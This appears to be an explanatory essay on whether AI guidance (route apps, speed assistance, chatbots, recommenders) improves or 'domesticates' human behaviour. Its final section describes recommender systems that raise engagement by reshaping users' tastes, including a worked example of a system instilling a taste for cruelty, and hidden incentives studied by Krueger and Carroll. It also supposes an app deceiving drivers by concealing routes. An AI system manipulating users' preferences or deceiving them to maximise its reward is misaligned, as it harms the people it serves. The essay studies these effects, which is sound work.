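# AI assistants as moral guides and the domestication of human behaviour

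## What AI guidance is and why it raises a moral question

AI guidance is advice, prompting or direction from software about what to do next. Navigation apps choose routes, recommenders rank films, products or posts for each user, driving assistants warn and brake, and chatbots answer questions about jobs, illnesses and quarrels. A "guidance system" is any software that informs, recommends, warns, sets a default, converses or acts in order to shape its user's next step. Over the past decade or so, some philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether such systems could help people behave more ethically. Others have worried about how relying on them affects people.

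Suppose a driver is running late at twenty to nine in the morning. Her route app shows a turn off the main road that will save two minutes, and she takes it. The side street runs past a primary school, which the app doesn't show, and parents are walking their children across. The instruction settles a moral question, because it trades two minutes of her time against a slightly higher risk to the children and more noise and fumes for the people who live there. She might have accepted or refused that trade herself, but she never considered it because the app presented it as "turn left in 200 metres".

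Perhaps nobody at the app company thought about the school either. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher defines a personal AI assistant as software that takes a target from its user, such as the best restaurant in the area, and picks the option that scores best on some metric. On the school street the metric is travel time, so anything that does not affect it does not count. A passenger with a paper map could have suggested the same turn, and the driver can still see the children and slow down. But the app can give the same advice to every late driver in the district, not just one.

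### Six ways of guiding

Software can guide people weakly or strongly. A rough measure of its strength is how much a person has to do, or resist, to act differently from the way the software steers them. The table lists ways of guiding from weakest to strongest.

| Way of guiding | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Supplies a fact and leaves its use to the person | A map colours a congested road red |
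| Recommending | Ranks the options or picks one out | A streaming service puts one film at the top of the screen |
| Warning | Interrupts to flag a risk | A car beeps as it drifts over a lane marking |
| Setting a default | Puts one option into effect unless the person changes it | The next video starts by itself |
| Conversing | Answers, asks back and fits its reasons to the person | A chatbot talks a user through whether to confront a friend |
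| Acting for the user | Carries out the choice | An assistant books the appointment; a car brakes |

Most products use several of these at once. A navigation app informs drivers about traffic, recommends a road, and sets a default when it loads the fastest route before the driver has compared any others. Recommenders mostly recommend, but they also set defaults such as autoplay. AI co-pilots, which work alongside a person on a task such as driving or writing code, use nearly every type in the table. One in a car may display the speed limit, sound an alarm and hold the lane.

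Chatbots began as tools for conversation, but people increasingly use them to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or produce something. Outside work, asking it questions is still the most common type of use.

Conversation ranks above defaults in this order because it can change what a person thinks and wants, and so can keep shaping their choices after the chat ends. This ranking is open to dispute, since defaults affect even people who are paying no attention, and anyone can close a chat window.

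### Autonomy, nudges and deference

Autonomy means governing one's conduct by reasons and values that one accepts, or would accept on reflection, as one's own, though philosophers disagree about what this requires. A person can follow an instruction autonomously. If the late driver would still take the side street after learning about the school, the app has served a value she holds, whether or not that value is a good one. If she would be dismayed, the app has steered her by a standard she does not share.

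A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters people's choices, without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. The preloaded fastest route is a nudge because the driver can tap another road for free, but the designers can expect many drivers not to bother. A toll on the side street would not be a nudge, because it would change the price.

Deference is accepting a judgement because of who or what gave it, without understanding the reasons for it. Everyone does this. Danaher has an accountant do his tax returns, and nobody thinks less of him. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Sandel, in which a best man gets somebody else to write his wedding speech. That looks disrespectful even if the speech is good. A lot of the disagreement about AI moral advice is over whether getting a moral judgement from an AI is more like hiring the accountant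 or having somebody else write the speech.

A restaurant scene in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) shows why the answer may be "some of each". Flora has been listening to her friends argue about climate change and animal welfare, and now has to choose between local roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon and vegan quinoa. She does not know whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce, and it would be sensible to rely on a well-informed source for such facts. But she has also begun to doubt her assumption that ecosystems matter only for their usefulness. If she simply takes an app's word on that question, she has a new moral belief that she could not defend to her friends. O'Neill and colleagues count this among the neglected problems with such software, which may lead users to adopt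 beliefs and make decisions "without adequate reasons".

### Tool, adviser and mentor

The route app is a tool with moral effects because its output changes how its user treats other people. She doesn't ask it about right and wrong, and its makers may never have considered such questions.

An AI moral adviser is a system meant to help a person decide what is right. O'Neill and colleagues discuss one kind, the "artificial ethics assistant". They judge improvement by the user's own values, so the assistant would help Flora eat as she thinks she should. In 2022, they expected the most feasible early version to be a recommender with moral settings, such as a music service that leaves out songs with misogynistic lyrics. General-purpose chatbots already do more than that. Anyone can now describe Flora's whole predicament to one, including her doubts, and get an answer within minutes.

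A moral mentor makes a person better at judging and acting well without it. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish advice from training, which improves a capacity before the person needs it, and from "function facilitation", which helps the person exercise a capacity on the spot. They imagine Flora visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken. Flora has regretted overlooking the cook's feelings before, so an assistant reminds her to consider how her grandmother will feel if she refuses it. The assistant is a good adviser if Flora still needs that reminder at every family meal ten years later, but it has acted as a mentor if she thinks of the cook unprompted after a few months.

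We can tell an adviser from a mentor by switching the system off and seeing how the person manages. Danaher borrows a distinction from the design researcher Donald Norman that explains why performance with the system on is a poor guide. A person can do harder sums with pen and paper because the person and the tools together are more capable. The person's own task has changed from holding numbers in the head to writing them down and following a procedure, and they may or may not have become better at arithmetic. Similarly, Flora and her assistant might choose admirable lunches together while Flora alone is no wiser than before.

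One AI product can fill the roles of tool, adviser and mentor. A chatbot that drafts a curt email to a colleague is a tool with moral effects. It becomes an adviser when the sender asks whether the email is fair, and possibly a mentor if the sender gets into the habit of asking that question without the chatbot.

### How many people ask AI for advice

Asking AI what to do is now common, though estimates vary widely with the wording of the question. In the largest recent survey of young people, the polling firm Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look up information and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% combines practical advice, such as how to mend a bicycle,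 with moral advice, such as whether to forgive a friend. It also does not imply heavy use, since only 20% of the young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of all adults used them to search for information, the most common purpose. Medical advice and diet and fitness information each drew 20%, emotional support or advice 10%, and companionship 4%. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The health-policy organisation KFF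 found that 29% of Americans turn to AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, as reported in KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

Surveys about personal matters come closer to moral questions. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months, a broad category that includes chatting for amusement. Of that group, 53% turned to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven adult internet users. In the same group, 71% agreed that AI gave them good advice and 35% thought it sometimes agreed with them too much, so at least a few held both opinions.

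British figures look similar. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which 31% of weekly users sought personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. A quarter used chatbots at least occasionally for deep conversations, and the survey gave religion and morality as examples. Trust in chatbots was lower for relationships than for topics such as health or law, but 38% trusted them at least somewhat on relationships.

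Records of actual conversations suggest that few people label their question as a moral one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, in March and April 2026. About 6% of them sought personal guidance, defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The remaining quarter included ethics, along with parenting, law, spirituality and personal development. But the company filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a user wondering whether to take a job abroad and leave an ailing father behind would probably count under careers. As on the school street, the moral question is part of a practical one, so a count of "ethics" conversations will leave out most moral questions.

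People also report acting on the advice AI gives them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults either to discuss a health, career or relationship issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes or to chat with it about their hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said so. But 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice, so some of the reported compliance may be what people say after any friendly chat. The difference between the groups was still 16 percentage points, after a single conversation with a model that is now old. Those who received personal advice had no lasting gain in well-being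 over those who had talked about hobbies.

### Better people, or people who fit the system

Because so many people take advice from software, it matters whether AI guidance can make them better, meaning that they notice more of what is at stake, judge it more soundly and act on that judgement. It also matters whether the guidance can instead make people fit the systems. This second possibility is called domestication, a term from biology, where it has a stricter meaning. Applied to AI, it is the hypothesis that people's habits, skills and wants are changing lastingly, so that people fit the systems that guide them and depend on them.

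Some users already suspect something of the kind. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults had used a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the previous week. Among users, 39% said that they were growing overly dependent on it for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had at some point felt manipulated. These responses are good evidence that some users are uneasy, but rather weak evidence of domestication, because people can overestimate or underestimate their own dependence, and a habit that ends within a week of giving up the app is not a lasting change. Better evidence would be a measurable decline in a skill, or a shift in standards of normal conduct towards the behaviour the software rewards.

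Whether AI guidance improves people's behaviour is a separate question from whether it improves their moral judgement. An app that kept drivers away from schools at twenty to nine would make the streets safer immediately. After a year of using it, a driver who often ran late might have learned to think about school hours for herself, or she might have stopped looking out for children because she relied on the app to avoid them.

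## How navigation apps and driving assistants guide conduct

A navigation app will keep late drivers away from a school only if someone has included the school in its route calculation. The calculation is not very complicated, and most of the moral questions about route guidance concern what goes into it and how much of it the driver sees.

### From position to route

The app locates the car from satellite signals and matches its position to a digital map that represents junctions as points and the stretches of road between them as links. It then predicts how long each stretch will take to drive. Google Maps bases these predictions on current and past traffic, as Arora, Li and colleagues explain in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021).

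Next comes the cost function, a rule that gives each possible route a single number so that the software can pick the lowest. In the simplest version, the number is the predicted travel time. A richer version might be:

cost = minutes of driving + a × litres of fuel + b × trips past a school at opening time

Here a and b are exchange rates. If the designers set b at 3, driving past the school counts as much as three extra minutes on the road. The late driver's app then keeps her on the main road, because the side street saves only two minutes. If b is zero, the app sends her past the school. A designer who has never thought about schools has still set b at zero, so the cost function determines whose interests count even if nobody intended that.

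Commercial navigation services mostly choose routes by what matters to the driver. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings that several companies offer. TomTom's settings minimise travel time, balance time against distance, or balance time against fuel use. Mapbox favours routes with the lowest chance of a slowdown. Saving fuel also helps other people, but none of the descriptions mentions those who live along the route.

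Even a system built around welfare can leave out its effects on other people. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate an app that suggests outings. It subtracts the user's travel time and expenses from their likely enjoyment, and it can withhold a suggestion if the user is too likely to end up worse off. This takes more account of the user's welfare than sending people across town to whatever restaurant is popular. But the calculation includes other drivers only insofar as they delay the user, and it leaves out the fumes on other people's streets.

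The driver finally decides whether to follow a navigation app's route, and the app's makers can't be sure how many people will. Cornacchia and colleagues therefore assume that the services find the best route for each request separately and don't coordinate drivers for the good of the whole city. The companies keep their algorithms secret, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Two roads and a thousand drivers

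Giving each driver the best route can produce a bad result for all of them. Suppose 1,000 commuters drive into town every morning by one of two roads. Road A is long and wide and always takes 20 minutes. Road B is short and narrow and takes 20 × (x/1000) minutes when x drivers use it.

| Drivers on B | Minutes on B | Minutes on A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 (nobody there) | 20 |
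| 750 | 15 | 20 | 16.25 |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 250 | 5 | 20 | 16.25 |

B is faster as long as anyone is still on A, because it takes 19.98 minutes even with 999 cars on it. An app that gives each driver the faster road therefore ends up sending everyone down B, where they all take 20 minutes, the same as if B had never been built.

Total driving time is 20(1000 − x) + 20x²/1000 minutes, which is lowest when x is 500, an even split. This split cuts the total from 20,000 minutes to 15,000 without making anyone's drive longer, since drivers on A still take 20 minutes and drivers on B take 10.

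But the split is unstable. If a driver on A switches, B has 501 cars and takes 10.02 minutes, so she saves 9.98 minutes. Each of the 500 drivers already on B loses 0.02 minutes, or 1.2 seconds, which adds up to 10 minutes, slightly more than she saves.

This makes the moral case against switching surprisingly hard to state. If the driver switches, she adds about one second, on balance, to the whole town's travel time. But the other 499 drivers on A can reason the same way, and if they all switch, everyone is back to 20 minutes. A good reason to stay on A has to appeal to fairness or to what would happen if everyone switched, and she can't get either reason from arrival times on a screen.

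An app can keep drivers split between the two roads in several ways. One is concealment, where the app shows half the drivers only road A or falsely adds ten minutes to the estimated time for road B. This costs nothing and works until a driver compares routes with a colleague. The drivers on A are unknowingly doing the others a favour, and they would have good reason to be angry if they found out.

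Another method is to charge a toll. If everyone values time equally, a toll on B worth ten minutes of a driver's time makes the two roads equally attractive. Drivers gain nothing at first, because those on B pay the full value of the ten minutes they save. The whole benefit is in the toll money, so it matters who receives it. If some people would pay less to save ten minutes because they earn less, they will tend to take A.

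The drivers could also take turns. Half would use B on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, so that everyone averages 15 minutes and saves five minutes a day. This is fairer than keeping the same 500 people on A permanently. But drivers would still be tempted to cheat, because anyone whose turn it is to take A can save about ten minutes by ignoring the rota.

Finally, the app could give reasons. It might tell a driver that B is ten minutes faster today, that the town keeps half its drivers off B to keep it fast, and that she will have B tomorrow. She could still switch to B, and some people would.

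Of these methods, only giving reasons amounts to moral guidance. Concealment makes drivers behave considerately without thinking about anyone else. A toll gives them a selfish motive to do the considerate thing, which may be good policy, but it works just as well on a driver who doesn't care about others. A rota shares the burden fairly, but a driver can act on that fairness only if someone explains the rota to her. Otherwise, she is in the same position as a driver whose app hides road B. Giving reasons is probably also the least effective way to maintain the split between the roads, so a town that wanted both short journeys and informed drivers would do best to combine reasons with the rota.

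### What happens when most drivers use an app

Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records to estimate where people were driving. They compared Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings (fastest, shortest and eco-friendly). For each of the six, they raised the share of drivers who followed it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran every step ten times with different drivers. The remaining drivers took a route close to the fastest, with random errors to imitate imperfect knowledge of the city.

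The researchers measured carbon dioxide (CO2) and "route diversity", the number of road segments that at least one car uses. Diversity rose very slightly while few drivers used an app. It began to fall somewhere between about 25% and 50% adoption, because the apps send people with similar trips down the same efficient roads.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | CO2 per car in light traffic, full adoption | CO2 per car in heavy traffic |
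|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 2.2–5% lower | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 6.6–11.1% lower | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; Bing Maps and Mapbox did best at 60–70% |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | Between 3.7% lower and 2.4% higher | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; at high adoption, up to 9.1% higher than with no app |

Rome looks most like the two-road example, with too many drivers on a few major roads that were already busy. In Milan, the apps moved traffic onto main roads that had room for it, and two of the companies' services cut emissions by about a fifth even when everyone used them. Navigation apps help a lot in some places, so the study doesn't show that they make cities worse, but the benefit often disappears when most drivers take the same advice.

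The researchers also tried an artificial grid of streets. When all the cars were going the same way, using fewer roads did no harm and emissions kept falling, but the benefit levelled off when two streams of traffic had to cross. The damage comes from cars getting in each other's way at shared junctions, which an app that plans one trip at a time leaves out of its calculations.

To keep out accidents and roadworks, Cornacchia and colleagues asked each service for routes based on typical traffic, so the simulated drivers never received a detour round a jam that had just formed. This is an important limitation, because live detours might spread cars out again. The researchers instead expect concentration to get worse once the altered traffic becomes the data for the next recommendations, but they did not test this.

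In all three cities, the apps moved traffic towards motorways and main roads and away from places like the school street. High-capacity roads make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan as adoption rose from zero to 100%. People who live beside those roads get the extra noise and fumes.

There is less evidence about residential streets. Cornacchia and colleagues cite earlier research in which navigation moved traffic from highways to local streets, parks and tourist spots. This may be consistent with their own results, since main roads can gain traffic overall while a few convenient side streets gain it too. If a quiet street goes from five cars an hour to fifty, a citywide average will hardly change, but residents will notice. The researchers suggest that city authorities simulate traffic with and without the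 apps, check whether it grows around schools and hospitals, and ask the companies to compensate for any increase, which in the formula above means a b greater than zero.

### Routes that save fuel

Some companies already offer routes chosen for more than travel time. Google Maps has a fuel-efficient option that takes account of traffic and terrain, according to Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* reports Google's estimate that the option avoided 2.7 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024. For Brazil, Google estimates that 45 million people took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025 and together saved 2.1 million litres of fuel, which is less than 50 millilitres each for the month, or about three tablespoons.

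A saving that small is still worth having if it barely inconveniences drivers. But the estimates are the company's own, and they depend on assumptions about which routes people would have chosen without its product.

Simulations disagree about what happens when many people take the greener route. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one for the Madrid region in which CO2 fell by up to 10% and nitrogen oxides by up to 13% when traffic was congested and 90% of drivers took eco-friendly routes. In the Italian study, the benefit of TomTom's eco-friendly setting shrank when many drivers used it, much as it did for the others. If an app sends everyone down the same fuel-saving road, traffic backs up there and cars burn fuel while they wait.

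Ordinary navigation saves some fuel as well. Arora and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that people who used Google Maps cut their emissions by 1.7% and their travel time by 6.5% on average. Among those whose route the app changed, the savings were 3.4% and 12.5%. Traffic was lighter than usual because of the pandemic. These averages cover only the app's users, so they don't measure the effects on other drivers or on residents along the users' routes.

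Fuel-efficient routing is a modest example of software designed to take strangers' interests into account. Whether it is also moral guidance depends on what the app shows the driver. A driver who sees that one route takes a minute longer but burns less fuel can weigh the extra time against the fuel saved. If the app selects the greener route automatically, she pollutes less but may never know there was a choice.

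### Intelligent speed assistance

Lawmakers set speed limits, and driving software reminds the driver to follow them. Intelligent speed assistance detects the limit on the current road and prompts the driver when she exceeds it. The European Union has required it in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. Keeping to the limit is a legal duty and usually a moral one too, because speeding puts other people at risk.

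The car gets the limit from a camera that reads road signs, from a digital map or from both. The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). In a road test, the system has to identify the limit correctly over at least 90% of the distance, so a car can pass while being wrong for one kilometre in ten. Manufacturers choose between four kinds of feedback:

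- a flashing light, followed by a sound if the driver keeps speeding
- a flashing light, followed by a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal
- a stiffer pedal alone
- speed control, which reduces engine power to hold the car at the limit

The rules set exact limits on how long a driver must put up with warnings. If she does a steady 60 in a 50 zone, the light starts flashing within a second and a half and the sound follows after four seconds. The sound must stop within another five, even if she hasn't slowed down, "in order to minimise driver annoyance". It can start again if, for instance, she drops below the limit and then exceeds it, or enters a slower zone, but not if she simply carries on at 60.

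The system is designed to be easy to override. The parent law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), requires manufacturers to let drivers exceed the speed the system prompts. Even when the system controls the car's speed, the driver can go faster by pressing the accelerator harder, and manufacturers may not require her to push it all the way down. She can also turn the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. This makes it a nudge, with a default that a driver who wants to speed has to undo on every trip.

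The system may not keep or transmit data about particular incidents of speeding beyond what it needs to work, except where other vehicle laws require it, as with crash recorders. The user manual must also make clear that the driver is still responsible for observing the actual limit.

The actual speed limit may not be a safe speed. At twenty to nine in the morning, when children are arriving, 30 miles an hour outside a school might be legal but far too fast, and the car would give no warning. A driver who came to take the lack of a warning to mean that their speed was safe would drive worse with the system than without it, although nothing in the trials so far suggests that people do this.

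### What field trials found

The most informative trial took place in Britain, well before the EU's rules. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes how 79 drivers in Leeds and Leicestershire each used a car with speed assistance for six months of everyday driving. The assistance was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. It was a strong version that disabled the accelerator above the limit and could brake gently. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the pedal to the floor.

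| | Month 1 (off) | Months 2–5 (on) | Month 6 (off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distance over the limit, 30 mph roads | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Share of distance over the limit, 70 mph roads | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Speed not exceeded for 85% of the distance, 30 mph roads | 34.7 mph | 32.2 mph | 34.8 mph |
| Speed not exceeded for 85% of the distance, 70 mph roads | 78.0 mph | 73.7 mph | 76.9 mph |

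The fall in speeding looks small, partly because the engineers had left a margin so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them slightly exceed it on flat roads. The system more clearly reduced the fastest driving, which is more dangerous. Cars also braked suddenly less often per kilometre with the system on, but these events were too rare to prove much.

Once the system was off, speeding returned to about its original level, although Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, saw some signs that very high speeds stayed less common on 70 mph roads. The drivers' own control of speed was not measurably worse than before, even though most of them had relied on the feel of the pedal instead of watching the speedometer during the four middle months.

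The drivers' own reports were quite different from what the cars recorded. Their stated intention to speed was lowest at the end of the trial, after a month without the system. They also reported fewer mistakes and violations than before, and the numbers were still falling in that last month. Yet the data loggers showed them speeding about as much as they had at the start, so a study that relied on questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that the system had lastingly improved their driving.

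Drivers overrode the system for about 8% of the distance they drove on 30 mph roads and 16% on 70 mph roads, and they overrode it more often as they got used to it. Young drivers, men and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it most, so Lai and colleagues concluded that the drivers who most need the system tend to use it least.

Drivers found the system annoying, but not overwhelmingly so. Their satisfaction dipped in the first month with the system on, then rose, and was highest after the researchers switched it off. Drivers felt less safe with it when overtaking or in fast traffic, and felt under more time pressure. Even so, 54% were willing to have it in their own car if they could choose when to use it, and 56% thought all drivers should have to use it.

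Owners of current cars seem less patient. In January 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners, and 46% of those with speed assistance turned it off at least some of the time. Most of them felt they didn't need it. The systems also make mistakes, and one owner's car gave the limit in a 30 zone as 80. In an Austrian study of 228 drivers, reported in VOL.AT's *ÖAMTC Analysis*, faults and feeling patronised were among the causes of frustration with driving assistants.

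The British results may not carry over to cars that only sound a warning. *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist* reports that systems that actively support the driver reduced speeding by up to 53% in trials, but treats the effect of warnings alone as uncertain because people can ignore them. A system that leaves drivers no choice works better. Carsten (2018) describes a trial on two London bus routes in which drivers could override the limiter only in an emergency. The buses kept to the limit more, though less reliably downhill, and could also slow the traffic around them.

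### Instruction or compliance

Instruction, like mentoring, should leave people with something when the system is off, such as a fact they didn't know, a reason they now accept or a habit. By that standard, speed assistance in Britain mostly produced compliance. Even four months of it barely affected drivers' speeds in the month after it ended.

One exception is that after living with the system, drivers were less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner. Experience had given them a good reason to slow down. But they had also become more likely to think that speeding would make them feel good, which may be why the new belief had so little effect on their driving. Most people who speed know roughly what the limit is, but they need to care about it at the right moment, and a beep can direct their attention to the limit without making them care.

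A reminder can still be moral help, because the driver can see what action the system is prompting and which rule it is applying, and she can refuse. This is function facilitation, like Flora's reminder to think of her grandmother. A speed limiter on a bus, by contrast, works whether or not the driver agrees. Most route guidance gives the driver less information than a speed warning does, because it shows her an arrow without a reason.

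Compliance can protect other people as well as concern does. A child crossing the road is just as safe whether the driver slowed down out of concern or because the pedal pushed back. The driver's motive matters when the system is off, wrong, or not programmed for the situation. Similarly, a commuter who understood why it was her turn to take road A might well take it even when the app was down. If the app had only ever hidden road B from her, she would have no reason to avoid it.

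## How systems that learn from behaviour come to steer it

A driver types a destination into a route app, but a film recommender or a social-media feed usually has to infer what its user wants from what she has clicked, watched or skipped. Her clicks depend partly on what the system showed her. Such a system can score better by predicting her more accurately, or by changing her into someone who is easier to predict or to please.

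### A reward that depends on the user

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) gives a simple model of this relationship. It describes programs that choose actions to reach a goal and use the results to improve their model of the world. That world includes a person, and the program reaches its goal only if the person does something, such as click, buy or keep playing. For example, a video site's software picks a few clips, the user clicks one or leaves, and the software updates its model and picks again.

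In each round, the program chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An advert that earns 10p per click and has a 2% chance of a click is worth 0.2p, so the program would instead choose one that earns 3p per click and has a 10% chance, which is worth 0.3p. The program's designers set these values, which may differ from the user's own.

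Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a program can get a person to do what earns the program a reward. Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them, as when a site makes people sit through an advert before a video. Deception misleads people about what they will get, as clickbait does. Trading exchanges something the user wants for something the owner wants, such as a useful article for a click. Nudging exploits predictable habits in how people choose, without lying or changing the incentives, for instance by mentioning that friends have already shared the article.

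All four act on a single choice. Over months of use, a person's beliefs and wants may also change, because people learn by trial and error too. Burr and colleagues call these changes second-order effects and point out that they can be unintended. Part of the trouble is that the system can infer from a click that an item was tempting enough to click, but not why. People slow down to look at a car crash, and a system that treated slowing down as approval would show them more crashes.

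### Two kinds of video, ten rounds

A system that plans over many rounds chooses its behaviour to maximise its expected total reward:

V(π) = E[ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) ]

The policy, π, is the rule the system uses to decide what to show. In round 1, s₁ is the situation, including the user's tastes at that moment, and a₁ is the item the system shows her. R is the reward, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The horizon, n, is the number of rounds that count. E is the expected value, an average over chance, because the same policy will get more clicks on some days than on others. So V(π) is the average number of clicks the policy gets.

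Her tastes enter the formula only as part of the situation. But the situation in round 2 depends on what the system showed her in round 1, so the system can get more clicks by changing her tastes.

Suppose the system can show a user two kinds of video. In X, people restore old furniture. In Y, strangers humiliate each other in public. The user clicks on X with probability 0.5 every time. She clicks on Y with probability 0.4 at first, but being shown it once permanently raises that probability to 0.8.

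| Rounds that count | Expected clicks, always X | Expected clicks, always Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

A system that counts only the current round shows her furniture. One that looks even two rounds ahead shows her the humiliation videos. This loses a tenth of a click now but gains three tenths in every later round. Over ten rounds, the humiliation videos yield 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 clicks. The system gives her a taste for watching cruelty, which nobody asked it to do and which might dismay its programmers.

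A system that never plans can end up doing the same. Suppose it keeps an average click rate for each kind of video, shows the kind with the higher average, and occasionally tries the other. After two showings of Y, its expected average is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, which is higher than the other kind's 0.5, so the system will tend to switch to Y and stay there.

The jump from 0.4 to 0.8 is invented, but experience does change tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

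The change may also be benign. If Y were choral music, most people would be glad that the system had introduced them to it. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) starts from the observation that people often have to try things to discover what they value. The first showing might therefore have revealed a taste the user already had, and her clicks would look the same as if it had created one. The paper's economic model suggests that variety is one way to tell good exposure from bad. Varied experience lets a person learn what she likes, while narrow experience can preserve a mistaken preference because she learns nothing about the alternatives. In the example, the system shows the user only Y after the first round, so she never finds out whether she would have preferred a third kind of video.

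### Incentives that designers overlook

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that making a system count only the current round may not stop it from steering behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. This can be good, as when a working collision alarm lowers the accident figures. The paper focuses on incentives that a learning system normally ignores but may start to follow after a seemingly harmless change to its training.

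In one test, the learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners rarely did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate collected the later rewards, so they were copied more often, and large populations often ended up cooperating. The objective still counted only one round, but selection favoured learners that gave up points now for more later. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed retains the most users after a month probably selects in a similar way.

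Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. It worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. There, selection made the recommender accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift faster. The audience usually ended up with only one type of reader. Because the researchers built the drift into their simulated readers, the experiment doesn't measure how strong it is in real ones.

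Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how planning by a recommender affected simulated users whose tastes changed over time. Some tastes made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

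| Recommender | Score by current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the current round | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got the most engagement, but users would have found its choices worthless by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less. Penalising shifts away from users' original tastes, or from those they would have developed with a random feed, largely solved the problem in the simulation. But it cut engagement by about 30% compared with unrestricted planning, a loss that few companies would accept voluntarily. The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which manipulation increases engagement, which may not hold on every platform.

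Long-term objectives are already in commercial use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that rewards recommendations for the behaviour that follows, including deeper sessions and uses of the site beyond a person's established interests. The system improved engagement and retention in experiments on live users, and the company has deployed it on several parts of the site. Engagement figures don't show whether people were happy to discover new interests or the feed gave them those interests.

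### Whose tastes should count

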